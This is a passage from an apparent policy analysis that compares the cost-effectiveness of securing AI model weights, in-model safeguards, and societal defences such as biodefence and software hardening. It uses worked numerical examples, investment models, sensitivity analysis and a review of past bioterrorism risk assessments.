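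At $20 million a year, the Great Refactor would cover its direct cost if it prevented 0.01% of the $200 billion in losses, although users' installation costs would raise that threshold. But even a saving many times larger would not show up in the global figures. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to detect a gradual rise in cybercrime caused by AI, so they must also be too poor to detect a gradual fall. Preventing $10 billion of losses a year would change their central estimate by 2%, while the top of their range is ten times the bottom. A better test would be to give randomly chosen hospitals or small firms help with installing fixes, then compare their break-ins and losses with those of similar organisations that didn't get the help.

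## Which defence gives more per dollar when the estimates are combined?

No defence gives the most per dollar under all plausible inputs. Weight security does better than societal defence if a theft would cause very great harm, but worse if it would add little to the harm that epidemics and ordinary cybercrime cause anyway. In-model safeguards can beat both because they are so cheap, but only against thieves who can't remove them. Much of the evidence needed to tell which case applies is missing, so the calculation below starts with invented numbers and replaces them where possible.

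### What each defence averts

The accounting equation implies that a purchase that changes only one of its quantities averts the following amount of harm each year, for one attacker class and one kind of harm.

| Defence | What changes | Harm averted per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | *q* falls by Δ*q* | Δ*q* × *H* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *r*) |
| In-model safeguards | *m* rises by Δ*m* | Δ*m* × *q* × *H* × (1 − *r*) |
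| Societal defence | *r* rises by Δ*r* | Δ*r* × (*q* × *H* × (1 − *m*) + *B*) |

One payment usually affects several attacker classes and kinds of harm, so we add up the harm averted across all of them before dividing by the cost.

### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. A thief has a 20% chance of stealing a model each year, a theft causes $100 billion of extra harm, and baseline harm is $20 billion a year. No defences are in place yet (*m* = *r* = 0). Expected harm is then $40 billion a year, half of it from theft.

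| Defence | Cost per year | Effect | Averted per dollar if *H* = $100 billion | Averted per dollar if *H* = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | $2 billion | *q* falls from 20% to 5% | $7.50 | $0.75 |
| Societal defence | $2 billion | *r* rises from 0 to 10% | $2.00 | $1.10 |
| In-model safeguards | $0.1 billion | *m* rises from 0 to 5% | $10.00 | $1.00 |

When *H* is $100 billion, security averts $15 billion of harm, societal defence $4 billion and in-model safeguards $1 billion. If *H* is $10 billion, the returns on security and in-model safeguards also fall tenfold, but the return on societal defence falls by less than half because baseline harm stays the same.

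Security and societal defence cost the same here, so they tie when they avert equal amounts:

$$0.15H = 0.10\,(0.20H + \$20\text{bn}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\$2\text{bn}}{0.13} \approx \$15.4\text{bn}$$

Security is the better buy above $15.4 billion, and societal defence is the better buy below it.

In-model safeguards have the highest return when *H* is $100 billion, but they avert the least harm because only $100 million can be spent on them. Their high return is a good reason to fund them first, but it is little help in deciding how to spend the next $2 billion.

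That return also depends on who the thieves are. If states are the only thieves and can remove any safeguard, *m* stays at zero and the $100 million averts no harm. If states account for 90% of the expected harm from theft and the safeguards prevent 5% of the remaining harm, the return is $1 per dollar instead of $10.

### Buying more than one

Suppose *H* is $100 billion and somebody buys both security and societal defence. Residual risk is then

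$$0.05 \times \$100\text{bn} \times 0.9 + \$20\text{bn} \times 0.9 = \$22.5\text{bn}$$

Together, the two avert $17.5 billion. This is $1.5 billion less than the sum of what each averts alone, because societal defence would have prevented 10% of the $15 billion even if the thefts had happened.

The overlap affects the return on some defences more than others. The next table gives each defence's return when it is the only one and when the other two are already in place.

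| Defence | Return if bought alone | Return if bought last |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | $7.50 | $6.41 |
| Societal defence | $2.00 | $1.24 |
| In-model safeguards | $10.00 | $2.25 |

In-model safeguards lose most of their value because good security leaves few thefts for them to act on. Studying each of the three defences separately would give the figures in the middle column, and adding up their benefits would overstate the total protection.

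The equation assumes that thieves don't change their behaviour, so it can miss a benefit of combining defences. Suppose an operation costs a criminal group $10 million and has a 20% chance of stealing a model worth $60 million to the group. The expected gain before costs is $12 million, so the group tries. If security cuts the chance to 17%, the expected gain falls to $10.2 million. If safeguards instead cut the model's value to $55 million, it falls to $11 million. The group still tries in either case. With both defences, the expected gain is $9.35 million, which is less than the operation costs, so a group that cares only about money gives up.

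*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* has a similar result for two defences within one organisation. In its model, a defender who can pay for both discovering weaknesses and responding to break-ins spends 2.58 units to reach the point where attacks stop being worthwhile, compared with 3.40 for one who can pay only for discovery. Faster response shortens each break-in, which also gives the attacker less reason to attempt one. The same could be true of weight security and societal defence, though nobody seems to have modelled it.

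### Credit for harm unrelated to theft

In the example, half of the harm that societal defence averts at *H* = $100 billion does not involve stolen weights. If we count only harm from theft, the return on societal defence falls from $2 to $1 per dollar. At *H* = $10 billion, it falls from $1.10 to 10 cents.

Under this narrower rule, there is no longer a break-even point. Security returns 7.5 times as much per dollar as societal defence at any value of *H*, because both returns are proportional to *H*.

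A finance ministry or a philanthropist who could spend the money on anything should count all the harm averted, since a death from natural influenza is as bad as one from an engineered virus. The narrow rule suits an agency whose job is to limit the damage from stolen AI models, if someone else is responsible for pandemics in general. It also suits an official who wants to know whether weight theft justifies adding to a biodefence budget that the government would have approved anyway.

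Even then, charging the entire cost to the theft budget is unfair. If half the benefit comes from preventing ordinary pandemics, the health budget could reasonably pay half the cost. The theft budget would then pay $1 billion to avert $2 billion in harm, which brings the return back to $2 per dollar. Splitting the cost in proportion to the benefits always gives each budget the same return as the whole programme.

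An analyst who counts all the benefits of societal defence should do the same for security. At *H* = $10 billion, security averts $1.5 billion of theft-related harm, and societal defence averts $2.2 billion of harm in total. Security would match that total if it also prevented $700 million a year of other losses, such as those from sabotage or stolen know-how. There seems to be no published estimate of those losses.

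### Putting in the researched figures

Baseline harm is the easiest of the invented numbers to replace. American pandemic losses average about $470–800 billion a year, depending on how often a pandemic like COVID-19 happens, and hardening could reduce at most about $200 billion of cybercrime losses. Both figures are far above the invented $20 billion.

The table below shows how large *H* would have to be for security to match societal defence, with the rest of the invented example unchanged. It covers the cases where $2 billion of societal defence prevents 1% and 10%, because nobody knows the real figure.

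| Baseline harm per year | Tie if *r* rises to 1% | Tie if *r* rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (invented) | $1.4 billion | $15.4 billion |
| $200 billion (cybercrime against organisations) | $14 billion | $154 billion |
| $470 billion (US pandemics, one every 34 years) | $32 billion | $362 billion |
| $800 billion (US pandemics, one every 20 years) | $54 billion | $615 billion |

If spending $2 billion a year cut pandemic losses by 10%, security would be the better purchase only if it prevented a theft that would do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the same spending cut losses by 1%, the break-even damage would be close to the $33 billion of extra harm that Righetti's scenario implies if dangerous weights become public four months early.

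The other inputs are harder to replace.

| Input | Range from the evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *q* today, for a leading state | 27% to nearly 100% a year | Any direct estimate; 27% is for a developer whose security just matches the attacker |
| *q* at SL5, for a leading state | 5–11% a year | A test; the range comes from a definition of SL5 |
| Cost of SL5 for a developer with one gigawatt site | $0.8–5.5 billion a year | A real budget; the low end uses invented assumptions, and the high end is Ladish's guess plus a 10% research slowdown |
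| *H* through bioterrorism | $3.3–33 billion | The chance that stolen weights become public; the low end assumes one theft in ten |
| *H* through cyberattacks or a state's strategic gain | None | Everything except illustrative sums |
| *m* | About zero for states | Any measurement for weaker attackers |
| *r* for biodefence | 1–20% for $2.5 billion a year worldwide | A measurement; 1% is an assumption, and 20% refers to the number of pandemics prevented |
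| *r* for software hardening | None | A measured fall in attacks or losses |

With these ranges, SL5 returns between 9 cents and $38 per dollar. The low figure combines the smallest fall in the chance of theft (from 26.5% to 11%), the highest cost and $3.3 billion of harm. The high figure assumes that theft is certain without SL5, that SL5 cuts the chance to 5% for $825 million a year, and that every theft leads to publication. Both figures leave out cyberattacks and strategic gain, so the true return could be higher.

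It could also be lower than 9 cents. On one reading of the Berkeley workshop poll, each company has only a little over a 3% chance of theft a year, which is already below what SL5 is supposed to achieve. Either at least one of those figures is wrong, or they describe different things.

SL5 covers its cost only if *H* is at least $0.9 billion under the favourable assumptions, or at least $35 billion under the unfavourable ones. The bioterrorism estimates fall between these two figures, so they don't show whether SL5 is worth buying.

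Stronger health systems would return between $1.90 and $64 per dollar if they prevented 1–20% of pandemic losses. This range includes only American losses, although the programme would protect the whole world. But preventing a fifth of pandemics may not prevent a fifth of the damage if the worst ones still happen. If the more expensive ASPR plan ($17.8 billion a year) prevented the same share of losses, it would return between $0.26 and $9 per dollar.

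IFP's estimate for rewriting old code implies a return of $4 to $20 per dollar spent, not counting the cost to users of installing the new versions. The whole project costs only $100 million, so the rest of a larger budget would have to go to other hardening work with a less certain return.

We can't give a range for in-model safeguards without a value for *m*, the share of the harm they prevent, but we can calculate how large *m* must be for them to pay for themselves. The computing for a filter on a model the size of GPT-4 costs about $650,000. Suppose staff and lost usefulness raise this to $10 million a year. If the chance of theft is 26.5% and a theft would cause $3.3 billion of extra harm, the filter pays for itself by preventing just over 1% of that harm. That seems achievable when the original file leaks, but not when a state removes the safeguards first and its altered copy leaks.

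The ranges overlap too much to rank the three defences. They suggest that filtering and code rewriting are worth trying at current prices, because even a small benefit would cover their cost. Security and biodefence involve far larger sums, and the next question is how much of each to buy.

### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much an ordinary firm should spend on protecting information. In their model, *L* is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one. An attempt succeeds with probability *v* if the firm does nothing more, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending an amount *z* lowers the chance of success to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the firm's net benefit is

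$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z$$

Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the last one. The firm should stop spending when the next dollar would avert exactly a dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb solved this for two families of curves:

$$S = \frac{v}{(\alpha z + 1)^{\beta}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad S = v^{\alpha z + 1}$$

Here α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both families, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss. For the first family, the largest share of the expected loss that can be worth spending is $(\beta/(\beta+1))^{\beta+1}$. This is 25% when β is 1 and 30% when β is 2, and it approaches 37% as β grows.

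In the accounting equation, the expected loss from theft is *qH*. In the invented example, this is $20 billion a year when *H* is $100 billion, so the limit is $7.4 billion and the $2 billion programme is well within it. When *H* is $10 billion, the limit is $740 million and the programme is much too large, which is consistent with its return of 75 cents per dollar.

Security looked like a bad buy in the example when the only options were to spend $2 billion or nothing, but a smaller programme could still be worthwhile. If *q* follows the first curve with β = 1 and reaches 5% at $2 billion, the best amount to spend at *H* = $10 billion is about $490 million a year. This cuts *q* from 20% to 11.5% and returns $1.73 per dollar, more than the $1.10 from societal defence.

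Some early steps to secure weights seem to be cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that closing the gaps in weight security would take substantial investment, but that developers could make some improvements fairly quickly if they coordinated.

### Where the rule fails

The 37% limit is much less general than it sounds. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, reports that mathematicians have extended the limit to many other curves, but that it can fail when their assumptions don't hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a curve that meets all the original conditions and makes it worth spending up to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical condition about smoothness, the share could come arbitrarily close to 100%.

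His examples involve threats that enough spending removes completely. Suppose the expected loss is $10 billion, $9 billion would remove the threat, and each dollar up to that point reduces the risk by the same amount. Each dollar then averts about $1.11 of expected loss, so the best choice is to spend the full $9 billion. A security level that stopped an attacker class would be somewhat similar, though even SL5 leaves some risk.

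Gordon and Loeb also assume that a firm can't make attacks less likely, which rules out deterrence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who chooses how much to invest. The defender's best choice may then be to spend as much as the entire potential loss, and a defender who followed the original model would spend too little for a wide range of starting vulnerabilities. The attacker's choice matters for weight theft because a state can respond to better security by assigning more people to steal the weights.

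Other changes point towards spending less. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) applies the model over several periods and shows that an expected shift in technology can lower the best amount to spend today. For example, a $4 billion security system expected to last four years costs $1 billion a year, but if AI hackers make it useless after two years, it costs $2 billion a year.

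The most serious limitation, which Gordon and Loeb state themselves, is that they did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses, since someone who faces ruin may sensibly pay more than the average loss would justify. A stolen AI model that helps to start an epidemic or a war would be such a loss. I would therefore use the 37% limit to check what a company spends to protect its own commercial interests, not to cap what a government should spend.

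The second family of curves gives some support to people who think protection from states is hopeless. On these curves, spending that cuts a 50% chance of a breach to 25% would cut a 95% chance only to about 90%. In one of Gordon and Loeb's numerical examples, extra security is worth buying only if the chance of a breach starts between roughly 10% and 70%. The first family has no upper cut-off, and nobody knows which family is closer to the truth for AI developers.

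### All-or-nothing purchases

The smooth curves also ignore the possibility that half a security level gives almost no protection.

Suppose the first $1 billion of the invented programme cuts *q* only from 20% to 18%, and the second cuts it from 18% to 5%. At *H* = $100 billion, the first billion returns $2 per dollar and the second returns $13. A cautious buyer who judged the programme by the results of its first half might cancel it just before the larger gains. At *H* = $10 billion, the first half returns only 20 cents per dollar, so the $490 million programme is no longer attractive.

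The same thing happens across developers. Suppose four companies have equally good models, each with an independent 20% chance of theft a year. In this example, all the harm comes from the first theft because later ones add nothing. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 59%. Security costs each company $2 billion a year and cuts its chance of theft to 5%.

| Companies secured | Chance of at least one theft | Harm averted by the latest $2 billion, per dollar (*H* = $100 billion) |
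|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | |
| 1 | 51% | $3.84 |
| 2 | 42% | $4.56 |
| 3 | 31% | $5.42 |
| 4 | 19% | $6.43 |

Here returns increase with spending, because the thief has fewer easy targets left. This is a strong argument for common standards. It also means the $7.50 in the original example is too high for a developer whose rivals have similar models and weaker security.

Large subsidies for basic security can weaken companies' incentive to go further, according to simulations in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026). The paper models a planned Japanese scheme that will give companies three, four or five stars for cybersecurity. Companies can declare that they meet the three-star standard, with confirmation from a security expert, but need outside certification for four stars. In the model, companies seek three stars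 to avoid losing customers and four to win new ones. Large subsidies for three stars can lead them to settle at that level, which satisfies the minimum requirement.

The companies in Kanai and Matsuura's model are only loosely comparable to AI developers, because they are suppliers who need ratings to win business. But a government that subsidised SL3 could create a similar problem if the main danger came from states. The model also assumes that a public rating leads attackers to pick easier targets, which fits AI developers poorly because a state that wants the world's best AI model has few other targets.

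Protecting fewer models would make the step smaller. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proven technology is already enough to build SL5 sites that run trained models. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make these sites unsuitable for most purposes, but RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Nobody appears to have published a price for such a site, and it couldn't protect a model still in training elsewhere.

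### What each position requires

Spending the next dollar on weight security makes sense only if a theft gives the thief something valuable for a long time. At the invented rate of $2 billion of extra harm a month, the $15.4 billion tie corresponds to a lead of just under eight months. Gekker and colleagues argue that a rival with stolen weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, so a lead of years is hard to defend for a model already on sale, though more plausible for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research.

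They also have to believe that rivals can't easily get the same capability by distillation. Brundage supports this with DeepSeek's R1, which performed worse than OpenAI's best models on several benchmarks even if DeepSeek trained it partly on OpenAI's outputs. That comparison is from early 2025, and distillation may have improved since. Finally, they have to believe that security works against states without slowing research too much. Brundage aims to make stealing a model much more expensive than building an equal one. Security spending can stop at that point, since a rational rival would then build its own.

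Somebody who prefers in-model safeguards can accept that theft is likely, but has to expect much of the harm to come from people who can't remove the safeguards. This is easiest to believe about bioterrorism after a leak of the original file. They also have to expect removal to stay difficult as coding agents improve. As *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out, a safeguard stops mattering once removing it costs more than training an equal model from scratch. The cost of training therefore limits the cost a safeguard can impose, and it falls every year. If it drops by a factor of four annually, as Ord estimates, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $6 million in two years.

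The case for societal defence depends least on beliefs about theft. Even with *q* at zero, the invented programme averts $2 billion of harm a year for $2 billion. Its supporters must still believe that extra spending would noticeably reduce the harm, that governments wouldn't have spent the money anyway, and that respirators, vaccines or patches can reduce this kind of harm. If the main worry is a rival state's military advantage, the *qH* term drops out of the formula for societal defence, and the return stays at $1 per dollar however much damage the theft does.

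## Which inputs decide the answer, and how uncertain is it?

The estimated return on SL5 ranges from 9 cents to $38 per dollar because the uncertainties in three inputs compound: how much SL5 reduces the chance of theft, how much extra harm each theft causes, and how much SL5 costs. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the result. For a choice between weight security and biodefence, the most important inputs seem to be the extra harm from a theft and the share of pandemic losses that biodefence prevents. But whether the analysis counts ordinary pandemics can matter more than either.

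### One input at a time

The simplest method sets every input to a central value, then moves one input to each end of its range while holding the others fixed. It is easy to interpret because any change in the result must come from that input. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) reports that most applied work still uses this method.

The weakness of changing one input at a time is that it never tests two extreme values together. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain this with geometry in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners, because every point tested lies within a ball that fills about half of the cube. With five inputs the ball fills 16% of the space, and with ten only 0.25%.

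They also suggest that some analysts avoid varying all the inputs at once because the full range of results would be embarrassing. A client who wants to know whether a project is worthwhile may not want to hear that it could bring either large gains or large losses.

### Dividing the variance

The alternative is to vary all the inputs together and divide the variance of the result (a measure of its spread) among them. For a result *Y* and an input *X*<sub>i</sub>, the share is

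$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

An input's first-order sensitivity index is the fraction by which we should expect the variance of the answer to fall if we learned that input's true value. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) also describes a total index, which also includes the effects the input has in combination with others.

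Leaving the other defences aside, the return on weight security is Δ*q* × *H* / *C*, where Δ*q* is the fall in the annual theft probability and *C* the annual cost. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

$$\log(\text{return}) = \log \Delta q + \log H - \log C$$

If the inputs are independent, their variances on the log scale add up. If their distributions also have similar shapes on that scale, each variance is proportional to the square of the width of the range. Suppose *H* spans three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000), and Δ*q* and *C* span one each. Then *H* accounts for

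$$\frac{3^2}{3^2+1^2+1^2} = \frac{9}{11} \approx 82\%$$

and the other two for about 9% each.

If each range is a 90% range and each distribution is lognormal (bell-shaped on a log scale), the 90% range for the return spans a factor of about 2,100. Learning *H* exactly would narrow this to a factor of 26. Learning the cost exactly would narrow it only to a factor of about 1,450, so a detailed study of the price of shielded buildings would hardly help.

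### Where the shares mislead

The shares change if we measure the return in dollars instead of logarithms. *H* alone then explains 37% of the variance, and Δ*q* and *C* explain 0.3% each. The remaining 62% comes from combinations of these inputs, because a high *H* raises the return most when security is also effective and cheap. The log scale suits questions about whether one defence returns several times as much as another, while the dollar scale gives more weight to rare, very large returns.

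*H* and Δ*q* may rise together, because states will probably try harder to steal a model that would give them a longer lead. If the logarithms of *H* and Δ*q* have a correlation of 0.5, the total in the example rises from 11 to 14. The extra 3 units come from both inputs jointly, and there is no unique way to divide them.

The squared-width rule also fails for societal defence, because baseline harm is added to the harm from theft. Suppose *q* is 20%, baseline harm is $200 billion a year and *H* could be anything from $1 billion to $1 trillion. The harm that societal defence can act on then ranges only from $200.2 billion to $400 billion, so a thousandfold uncertainty in *H* changes the return by a factor of two.

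The range for *H* may omit rare catastrophes if it is based on ordinary fraud and espionage, and the variance calculation would then omit them too. If a theft has between a 0.1% and a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, this adds between $1 billion and $100 billion to *H*.

### Which inputs matter here

The table below compares SL5 at one developer with the $2.5 billion programme of stronger health systems, using the ranges gathered so far. The comparison assumes that the inputs are independent and lognormal and that each range is a 90% range. With every input at its central value, the midpoint of its range on a log scale, SL5 returns about $1.90 per dollar and the health programme about $11. The last column shows how far each input would have to move, by itself, to make the two returns equal. This calculation ignores the small part of the health programme's benefit that comes from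 theft.

| Input | Range | High end ÷ low end | Share of variance | Central value | Value for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pandemic losses prevented (*r*) | 1–20% | 20 | 42% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Extra harm per theft (*H*), bioterrorism only | $3.3–33 billion | 10 | 25% | $10 billion | $61 billion |
| Annual cost of SL5 | $0.825–5.5 billion | 7 | 17% | $2.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Fall in annual theft probability (Δ*q*) | 15.5–95 points | 6 | 15% | 38 points | Impossible |
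| Baseline harm (*B*), US pandemics | $470–800 billion | 1.7 | 1% | $613 billion | $105 billion |

Biodefence stays ahead when any single input changes within its range, but changing two together can put security ahead. If biodefence prevents only 1% of losses and *H* is $33 billion, SL5 returns about $5.90 and biodefence about $2.50. Under the table's assumptions, security is the better buy about 10% of the time.

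That 10% is not a forecast, mainly because the range for *H* is too narrow. The range leaves out cyberattacks, strategic gain and much of the uncertainty in Righetti's estimate of deaths, whose 90% range alone spans a factor of about 250. If *H* spans a factor of 1,000 around the same central value, its share of the variance rises to 75%, and security is the better buy 23% of the time. Security would be the better buy even more often if the missing harms also raised the central value.

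SL5 could lower *q* by at most 100 percentage points, and only if theft were certain today and SL5 ruled it out completely. To tie with biodefence, it would have to lower *q* by more than 200 points. Better evidence about theft could show whether SL5 covers its own cost, but it couldn't put SL5 ahead of biodefence unless another input also changed.

Catch-up time is part of *H*. Its range looks narrow, but a factor of two could still reverse the ranking in the earlier invented example. Recent measurements of the lag between open and closed models mostly fall between four and eight months, and the break-even lead in that example was just under eight months.

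Baseline harm has the narrowest range of any input, but the result depends heavily on whether the buyer counts it, which measurement can't settle. If the buyer leaves it out, the return on biodefence falls from $11 to about 10 cents, and SL5 is easily the most cost-effective option.

### How good are the experts' numbers?

Many of these ranges rest on the judgement of small groups of people, often chosen because they already work on the problem. Murray and colleagues found that SaferAI's nine cybersecurity experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while damage has no upper limit. Their disagreement also grew as the tests that the AI was supposed to pass became harder. Both findings suggest that estimates of *H* are especially uncertain, because *H*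 is a quantity and concerns models more capable than any that people have experience with.

The language models used in place of experts gave narrower ranges than people did, especially for the most capable AI. Using these models more widely would understate the uncertainty in *H*.

Asking more people helps less than one might expect if they share assumptions. Suppose each of *n* experts makes an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

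$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With nine experts and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average estimate is 0.56σ². Two independent experts would bring it down to 0.5σ², and no number of experts this correlated could bring it lower. Experts who have read the same RAND report and attend the same workshops could easily be this correlated.

Forecasters also have a poor record on AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters" with strong records. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. However, FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most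 of all.

The same thing happened more recently. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how well the best AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, but the result still came about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. Forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

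It is hard to say which defence this favours. If AI improves faster than experts expect, weak attackers become dangerous sooner and current estimates of *q* are probably too low. Open models may also catch up sooner, which would lower *H*, and defenders may find and fix flaws faster. The record therefore supports widening the ranges more than it supports moving them all in one direction.

Survey wording can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) revised its report after readers noticed an error involving a question about other people's judgements, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's description of the panel. The Berkeley workshop's 78% is just as easy to misread.

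### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The closest precedent for this kind of calculation, a bioterrorism risk assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006, ended in a public argument. The assessment covered 28 biological agents and was meant to guide spending on biodefence. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, including the terrorists' choices of agent and target. DHS combined these probabilities with estimates of the consequences and ranked the agents by risk.

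DHS had asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review the method. In 2008 the council's committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The main objection was that terrorists watch what defenders do and choose accordingly, so the probability that they take a particular course "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

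Five committee members made the case more bluntly in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that experts using the DHS method before September 2001 would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as a target and another to aircraft as the weapon, and that multiplying the two would have made the threat look insignificant. The example is not entirely fair, because an assessment adds up many unlikely scenarios and their total can be large. But it shows how a fixed probability can understate the risk from a plan that an attacker has good reason to choose.

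The committee also criticised DHS for reporting only relative risk, with the total set to 100. Such figures can show that one agent is twice as dangerous as another, but not whether reducing either risk is worth $1 billion. The committee found the epidemic models more detailed than the data could support.

DHS (2008) rejected most of this in a response to the draft. It said its intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. It found only one real mathematical error, which did not affect the results, and accused the committee of reviewing the wrong epidemic model. It also said that the officials who used the assessment had asked for relative risk, and that a simpler analysis run in parallel had confirmed 75–80% of the rankings. A later public statement, *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, committed the department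 to adopting every recommendation that was credible and substantiated.

DHS was right that a good analyst can take an enemy's aims into account, but the result is a single number that stays the same when the defences change, so it is unsuitable for comparing them. The parallel analysis is also weak support, because it came from the same department and could share the same mistakes.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which even accurate probabilities lead to a bad decision. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000.

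Plan B looks better for the attacker, so the defender seems to have good reason to protect only against B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A. The expected number of lives saved is then

$$\text{heavy protection against B: } 0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000$$

$$\text{light protection against both: } 0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000$$

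The defender's probabilities were correct, but the attacker acted on better information. Replying to their critics, Brown and Cox argue that asking analysts to account for what terrorists know may be worse than useless when the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

### Attackers who adapt to every defence

Like the DHS assessment, the accounting equation used here is flawed because it treats *q* as a fixed input. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A state can run one major operation a year against a developer. It can go after the weights, with a 20% chance of succeeding and causing $10 billion of harm, or the training methods, with a 15% chance of succeeding and causing $8 billion. The state goes after the weights because the expected harm is $2 billion, compared with $1.2 billion for the methods.

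Security costing $1 billion a year then cuts the chance of stealing the weights to 5%. If the state keeps trying to steal them, expected harm falls to $500 million, and security averts $1.50 of harm per dollar spent. If the state switches to stealing the training methods, expected harm is still $1.2 billion, and security averts only 80 cents per dollar.

Attackers can respond to societal defences too. Someone with a stolen model who sees that a country has stockpiled respirators may attack its power grid instead. An analyst therefore has to assess the defences together, assuming the attacker chooses the best response to them.

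Attacker-defender models do this. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's report, the National Academies describe one with three stages. The defender makes investments that the attacker can see. The attacker chooses the most damaging attack that remains, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever the investments paid for:

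$$\min_{d}\;\max_{a}\;\min_{m'}\;\big[D(d,a) - M(d,a,m')\big]$$

Here *d* is the set of defences, *a* the attack and *m*′ the response. *D* is the damage before the response and *M* the damage the response prevents. The probability of each attack doesn't appear, because the model calculates what the attacker will do. Researchers and students at the Naval Postgraduate School had already built more than a hundred models of this general kind, many of them for infrastructure.

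The committee also suggested game theory, decision trees in which the terrorist makes the most damaging choices, and red teaming, in which people play the attackers. Red teaming is relatively cheap and can reveal overlooked weaknesses, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget among defences.

DHS objected that these models overestimate how well terrorists can plan. Its own specialists couldn't always predict the consequences of a biological attack, so a terrorist group was unlikely to find the most damaging one. DHS argued that the models should instead use the damage attackers expect to cause, which is even harder to learn. The committee replied that an attacker who doesn't aim for the most damaging attack does less damage than the models predict, so the models err on the side of caution.

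For stolen weights, the assumption of a well-informed attacker fits a leading state much better than a criminal group. A cautious model can also lead a developer to waste money preparing for the perfect attack when ordinary ones are far more common. It removes one set of guesses from the calculation but still requires estimates of damage, so *H* remains as uncertain as before.

### Choices that hold up across many inputs

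Someone who can't find the right probabilities can use robust decision-making, which means looking for a choice that does acceptably under all the plausible ones. Brown and Cox recommend a strict version, in which the defender lists every probability consistent with what they know and picks the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

The earlier invented example illustrates this. The budget is $2 billion, and *H* is either $10 billion or $100 billion. A third option is to divide the money, and we assume that half the money buys half the effect.

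| Use of $2 billion a year | Harm averted if *H* = $10 billion | Harm averted if *H* = $100 billion | Harm remaining if *H* = $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | $1.5 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion |
| Societal defence | $2.2 billion | $4 billion | $36 billion |
| Half on each | $1.8 billion | $9.1 billion | $30.9 billion |

Weight security has the smallest worst-case loss, so it is the best choice under Brown and Cox's rule. But a finance ministry might want every purchase to avert at least a dollar of harm per dollar spent in both cases, and only societal defence does that. Which choice is robust therefore depends on whether the buyer fears catastrophe or wasted money more. Splitting the budget isn't the best choice under either rule, and it looks worse if half a security programme gives almost no protection.

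There may be no simple answer once more input sets are tried. If $2 billion of societal defence prevents only 1% of harm instead of 10%, it returns 11 to 20 cents per dollar, and none of the three options passes the ministry's test. A real analysis would run thousands of combinations and look for what the failures have in common. Commey's 2,048 runs go part of the way, but counting how often each policy comes first doesn't show how badly it does in the other runs.

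A plan can also be robust because it can change. A government that had prepared for SL5, as IFP suggests, could hold off on imposing the strict rules unless the leading unreleased models turned out to be, say, more than eight months ahead of what rivals can build.

### What is a better number worth?

A study is worth paying for if its result could change what the buyer does. Suppose the buyer in the table thinks there is a 20% chance that *H* is $100 billion and an 80% chance that it is $10 billion. On average, weight security then averts $4.2 billion and societal defence about $2.6 billion, so the buyer chooses security.

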